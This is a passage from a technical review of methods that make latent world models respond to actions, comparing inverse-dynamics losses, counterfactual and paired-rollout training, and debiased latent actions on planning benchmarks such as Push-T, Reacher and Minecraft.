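If the encoder gave every frame the same vector, h could do no better than predict the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. A lower error requires latent vectors that carry information about the action, so this term alone rules out complete collapse. Ivashkov and colleagues drop the term that LeWorldModel uses to keep its vectors spread out. They trained the model on small test scenes with some dots that actions could move and others that moved at random. The latent vectors varied in as many directions as the actions could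 control, and carried little information about the random dots.

However, the inverse-dynamics loss can have a shortcut of its own. If the behaviour policy is exactly a = 0.5z, the network h can output 0.5z from the first frame alone, and the loss reaches zero without any information about what the action did. The loss therefore works only if the logged actions vary within a state. It is also computed on pairs of real frames, so it trains the encoder but doesn't directly train the predictor to respond to the action.

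Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, tested how well the loss protects a model from distractors, which were coloured rectangles at the edges of the image. They also trained their own model, which divides the latent vector into two parts. The first part receives the action, and training requires that the action can be recovered from it. The second evolves without the action, and training penalises the model if the action can be recovered from it. The planner uses only the first part. Each cell gives the percentage of plans that succeeded without distractors and then with two.

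| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | Divided latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86 → 7 | 66 → 10 | 61 → 48 |
| Push-T | 96 → 1 | 83 → 86 | 78 → 87 |
| Cube | 74 → 42 | 84 → 84 | 81 → 85 |
| TwoRoom | 87 → 33 | 99 → 98 | 95 → 95 |

The inverse-dynamics loss prevented the damage on three of the four tasks. With more distractors, the Sensorimotor model fell to 27% on Push-T and 46% on TwoRoom, while the model with the divided vector kept 57% and 82%.

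In the table, inverse dynamics appears to lower performance on Reacher by 20 points when there are no distractors, but Byrd and colleagues took the figures for the first two models from separate papers. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, trained both models under one protocol and found almost no difference on Reacher (67% and 66%) or Push-T (81% for both). On Cube, the Sensorimotor model scored 82%, against 59% for the other model. The apparent drop on Reacher may therefore come from differences in training.

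A more certain drawback is the loss of information about things the agent can't control. An inverse-dynamics model in Pong lost information about the ball, and a planner that ignores the uncontrollable part of a latent vector can't account for whether a door is open. The method also needs tuning. The weights that Byrd and colleagues list for the Sensorimotor model range from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on Push-T.

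#### Pushing alternative futures apart

*ActSWM* applies its losses to the predictions themselves. During training, the model predicts two futures from the same past, one with the recorded actions and one with all actions set to zero. At each predicted step, the first added loss is

max(0, cos(ẑ(recorded), ẑ(zero)) − 0.7),

which is positive whenever the two predictions have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

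A second loss requires a small network to read the action from each change in the latent vector, both in real frames and in predicted ones. This network has random weights that training never changes. If training could adjust it, the network might learn to pick up tiny differences, and the latent vectors would have no need to move apart. With fixed weights, the separation has a lower bound. If the network's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, and it recovers two actions a and a′ with errors ε and ε′, then the corresponding inputs differ by at least

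(‖a − a′‖ − ε − ε′) / L.

On recorded Minecraft play, the predictions of a LeWorldModel trained on long predictions had a similarity of 0.972 to the real future after 32 steps when the model was given the recorded actions, and 0.970 when it was given zeros instead. For the model trained with both losses, the similarities were 0.923 and 0.163. It was somewhat less accurate with the recorded actions, but its predictions depended much more on the actions.

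As in any input sweep, the prediction for zero actions is never checked against what would really have happened. The first loss also pushes the model to predict different futures even when the action makes no difference, such as when a player walks into a wall.

Planning results are better evidence that the response is useful. In 20 trials of each task, the new model placed a torch 20 times (19 for LeWorldModel), mined a stone block 19 times (10) and built a pillar 17 times (11). If the trials are independent, the difference in mining is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), but the difference in building could be (p ≈ 0.08). The planner chose among a few hand-written actions for each task, which is easier than searching over raw controls.

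#### Comparing the logged action with its neighbours

Wang and colleagues start from a failure in trained models. For a logged transition, they hold the recorded future fixed and look for a nearby action that the model predicts will lead closer to that future than the logged action. They often find one, but in the simulator it leads further from the recorded future than the logged action does. A planner with that future as its goal would choose the wrong action.

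Their remedy, action-consequence alignment, searches for such actions during training. Let E(a) be the squared distance between the predicted outcome of a and the recorded future, and let g be the gradient of E at the logged action a. The method takes one step of length ρ downhill to reach a rival action,

â = a − ρ g/‖g‖,

and adds the loss max(0, average of E(a) − E(â)), with the average taken over a batch. The loss is positive when the rivals explain the recorded futures better than the logged actions do.

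This term can't correct a model that ignores the action, because E(a) and E(â) are equal and the loss is zero. It can also penalise the true rule when the environment is noisy. Suppose the true rule in the one-number environment predicts 0.5 and noise moves the outcome to 0.8. A slightly larger action would have predicted the outcome better, so the true rule incurs a penalty, while a rule that ignores the action incurs none. Wang and colleagues combine the loss with one that prevents collapse, and their simulators have little noise, so these problems may not have arisen in their tests.

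The loss raised planning success for both LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model in all six evaluation settings. Most gains were between 1 and 6 points. The largest was 13.8 points, for the Sensorimotor model on a stricter version of TwoRoom. Each figure is an average over five planner seeds for one trained model, so it doesn't show how much success would vary between training runs. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but several of the gains are too small to rely on.

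The same search can also choose which new actions to try. Wang and colleagues started from models trained on 5% of the data for Reacher and Cube, restored the simulator to logged states, and executed the rival actions. For comparison, they took steps of the same length in random directions from the same states. The rival actions led to better planning than the random ones on both tasks, evidently because they were more likely to test something the model had wrong.

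#### When the action itself comes from video

Most video has no record of actions. A latent action model compares two frames and infers a vector that stands for the action between them, which a world model then takes as its action input. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in this inferred action. The vector only has to help reconstruct the second frame, so it can also carry information about the camera and the background. Wei, Zhou and colleagues tested the latent action model of DreamDojo, a large world model trained on human video. When they gave it the same frame twice, it still inferred a sizeable action.

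They add three losses:

- A reconstruction loss gives more weight to the hand or robot and the objects it handles than to the background.
- A contrastive loss pulls together clips of the same kind of action, such as pouring, and pushes different kinds apart.
- A calibration loss limits how much the vector can carry and pushes the inferred action towards zero when the two frames are identical.

These losses need no recorded actions, but they do need object masks from another model and coarse labels for the kind of action.

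Motion error is the distance, in pixels, between the motion of robots and objects in a generated video and their real motion. With robot actions as input, this error fell from 12.6 to 8.2 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 11.1 to 7.7 for one with 14 billion. With the action set to zero, unwanted motion in the larger model fell from 9.4 to 2.2. The improvement was much smaller, at 7% and 15%, when the action came from a different video. This test is the closest to planning, because the action does not belong to the scene. In a separate test, removing the calibration loss slightly reduced the motion error, so that part of the method does not help on every measure.

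Wei and colleagues also used the inferred actions to pretrain a robot policy. It had a higher success rate than a policy pretrained on DreamDojo's original latent actions, by 0.6 percentage points on LIBERO, 2.6 on LIBERO-Plus and 5 in randomised scenes from another benchmark. On LIBERO, however, the policy without either kind of pretraining did best, at 98.1% against 96.3%.

### Two futures from one saved state

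None of these losses supplies the real outcome of an alternative action. *Do-JEPA* does this by turning the simulator fork from a test into training data. From each saved state, the simulator runs once with an action a and once, with the same random numbers, with a reference action, which is usually to do nothing. The effect loss is

‖Δẑ − Δz‖²,

where Δz is the difference between the latent vectors of the two real futures and Δẑ is the difference between the two predictions.

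Three other kinds of loss apply to models whose latent representation has a separate slot for each object:

- The support loss concerns where the action enters. The model spreads the action over the slots with a mask, and the loss rewards weight on the slots that changed at the first step.
- The propagation loss concerns how the effect travels. If one object starts to respond a step after another, the loss opens a gate from the earlier one to the later one.
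- The invariance losses concern what should stay the same. One penalises predicted effects on objects that didn't respond. Another compares predictions for two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a pattern in the border of an image.

A model trained this way gets twice as many futures as one trained on a log, and the extra data alone could improve it. The control therefore trains on both futures as ordinary examples, without subtracting one from the other.

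The comparison isolates a change in emphasis. Let e be the prediction error for the action and e₀ the error for the reference. The control minimises

‖e‖² + ‖e₀‖² = ½‖e − e₀‖² + ½‖e + e₀‖².

The first part on the right is half the effect loss, so the control already learns about the effect. The second part is the error that both predictions share. The main Push-T experiment gives the effect loss a weight of 0.5, which doubles the weight on the first part.

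#### Which object did the action hit?

The support loss was tested on a synthetic system of four objects in a ring. Each action struck one object, and the effect then passed to the next. Three more slots held nuisance variables. A hidden cause linked these variables to the action during training, and the link was reversed at test time.

When a sparse mask restricted the action to one slot, the model chose a nuisance slot instead of the struck object in every test case. Adding the effect loss changed nothing, because the model could pass the effect on from whichever slot it entered. With the support loss, the model chose the right object in 99.95% of cases. That version also had a sharper mask, which the researchers didn't test separately, but the labels are the more plausible cause because sparsity alone doesn't determine which slot is right.

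The propagation loss recovered all four links in the ring, but it needs frequent enough observations. If two stages of an effect fall between consecutive frames, a chain from A to B to C looks the same as A acting on both B and C. When four stages fell within one observed step, the score for recovering direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 (1 is perfect), while prediction error hardly changed.

#### From pixels

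On Push-T, the researchers fine-tuned a released LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs. Compared with the control, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% across three new training runs. That error is measured in latent units, and each model has its own latent space. Measured as block movement, the error for pairs in which the block moved fell by only 7%, and both models were about as inaccurate as predicting no movement.

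These pairs used actions aimed towards or away from the block. The benefit of the effect loss depends on which interventions the training pairs contain. With training on natural sequences from the expert, the effect loss reduced the error in the block's movement by 13.5%, and the predictions were much better than predicting no movement. But a model trained on the aimed actions did about 6% worse than its control on natural sequences.

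A second set of experiments used a simulated robot finger that pushes a block. The researchers first had to remove a shortcut from their benchmark. They had sampled the pairs in which the block moved separately from those in which it didn't, so the positions before the push revealed whether the block would move. In the rebuilt version's training data, a visual cue predicted whether it would move.

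In tests with heavier blocks and changed friction, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20%. With only the visual cue reversed, it reduced the error by 3.9%. The loss helped least in the test aimed most directly at the shortcut, although the predicted effects varied much less with the cue.

These models learned from scratch, and their ordinary predictions became more than 50% less accurate than the control's. A lower weight or a later start avoided most of this cost:

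| Use of the effect loss | Change in ordinary error | Change in effect error under new physics |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, full weight | +52% | −20% |
| From scratch, quarter weight | +10% | −13% |
| Fine-tuning a trained control | −4% to +2% | −13% |

When the model received positions directly, the loss that compares irrelevant contexts reduced error under a reversed correlation by 44% and 55% on two Push-T runs, and raised ordinary error by about 4%. In models trained from pixels, the same idea raised ordinary error by about a third. Nearly all the error in physical predictions was in two directions of the latent space, and a penalty that treats every direction alike can damage these two while removing harmless variation in the others.

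#### No gain in planning

More accurate effect predictions did not lead to better plans. Fine-tuning the whole LeWorldModel on pairs reduced its planning success on Push-T from 94% to 54%. The control fell to 58%, so the paired data or the way of training on them caused most of the drop, not the effect loss. Fine-tuning on expert data alone left success at 94%.

The researchers then froze the original model and trained a small correction that is exactly zero for the reference action. They also penalised changes to the model's five-step predictions. Over 600 episodes, the corrected model succeeded in 87.7% and the original in 87.8%. This agrees with the 72 training runs of Min and colleagues, in which better responses brought no clear gain in planning. However, the correction reduced the effect error on natural actions by only about 2.5%, so a larger improvement might still help.

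### Do counterfactual actions need counterfactual targets?

*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) argues that a JEPA may never learn to use alternative actions if its targets come only from the log. The target encoder receives a future that already contains the action's effect, and the loss doesn't measure whether the model can predict what another action would have done. The paper tests this on a spring system in which velocity is hidden. The latent state is a density matrix, an object from quantum theory that can represent uncertainty about the hidden state. A matrix H(a) = H₀ + aH₁ determines how the latent state evolves, so the action affects it only through H₁.

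With logged futures as targets, H₁ was 3% as large as H₀. Radha and Goktas then drew new actions at random, simulated the resulting futures and used those as targets. H₁ became as large as H₀. When the model predicted the direction of the hidden velocity five steps ahead, it was right 77% of the time with the correct actions and 64% with wrong ones. Always giving the more common answer would be right 53% of the time.

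Counterfactual targets were not enough for every model. A standard recurrent network trained on them gave the same answer for every example and action. Similar recurrent networks trained directly on the question reached about 95%, so they had the capacity to solve it.

Counterfactual targets are not always necessary. All 20 models that Min and colleagues tested had learned to use the action by training on logged futures. Counterfactual targets are most valuable where the logged actions barely vary within a state. Radha and Goktas do not claim that their model is a competitive planner.

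### What each remedy needs and where it has helped control

The least demanding remedies have so far had the clearest results in closed-loop control, where a model's actions determine what it observes next.

| Remedy | What it requires | Result in control |
|---|---|---|
| Group and environment objectives | A label for each training example | None here: the tests used image classifiers |
| Targeted new actions | Freedom to explore; here also a restorable simulator | Better planning than random exploration on two tasks |
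| Recovering the action | Logged actions that vary within a state | Large gain on Cube, none on Reacher or Push-T |
| Separating futures | Logged action sequences | Clear gain on one of three Minecraft tasks |
| Comparing neighbouring actions | Logged transitions | Small gains in nearly every setting |
| Debiased latent actions | Object masks and coarse action labels | 0.6 to 5 points over the original latent actions |
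| Paired rollouts | A simulator that can restore a state exactly | No gain |
| Counterfactual targets | Access to the simulator's state | Not tested against other planners |

Inverse dynamics helped most where LeWorldModel's encoder had failed or the scene contained distractors, so there was a lot to repair. The paired correction started from a model that already planned well, and its design kept the new predictions close to the old ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that paired rollouts contain less useful information. Nobody has tried paired training on a task like Avoid-T, where the original model plans badly and an accurate response would matter more.

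Paired rollouts are also the hardest remedy to use outside a simulator, because two real trials never share the same noise. In the one-number environment, changing the action by 1 changes the outcome by 0.6, and one simulated pair is enough to measure this effect exactly. With independent noise, estimating the effect to within a tenth of its size takes about 140 pairs, and every trial would have to start from the same state.
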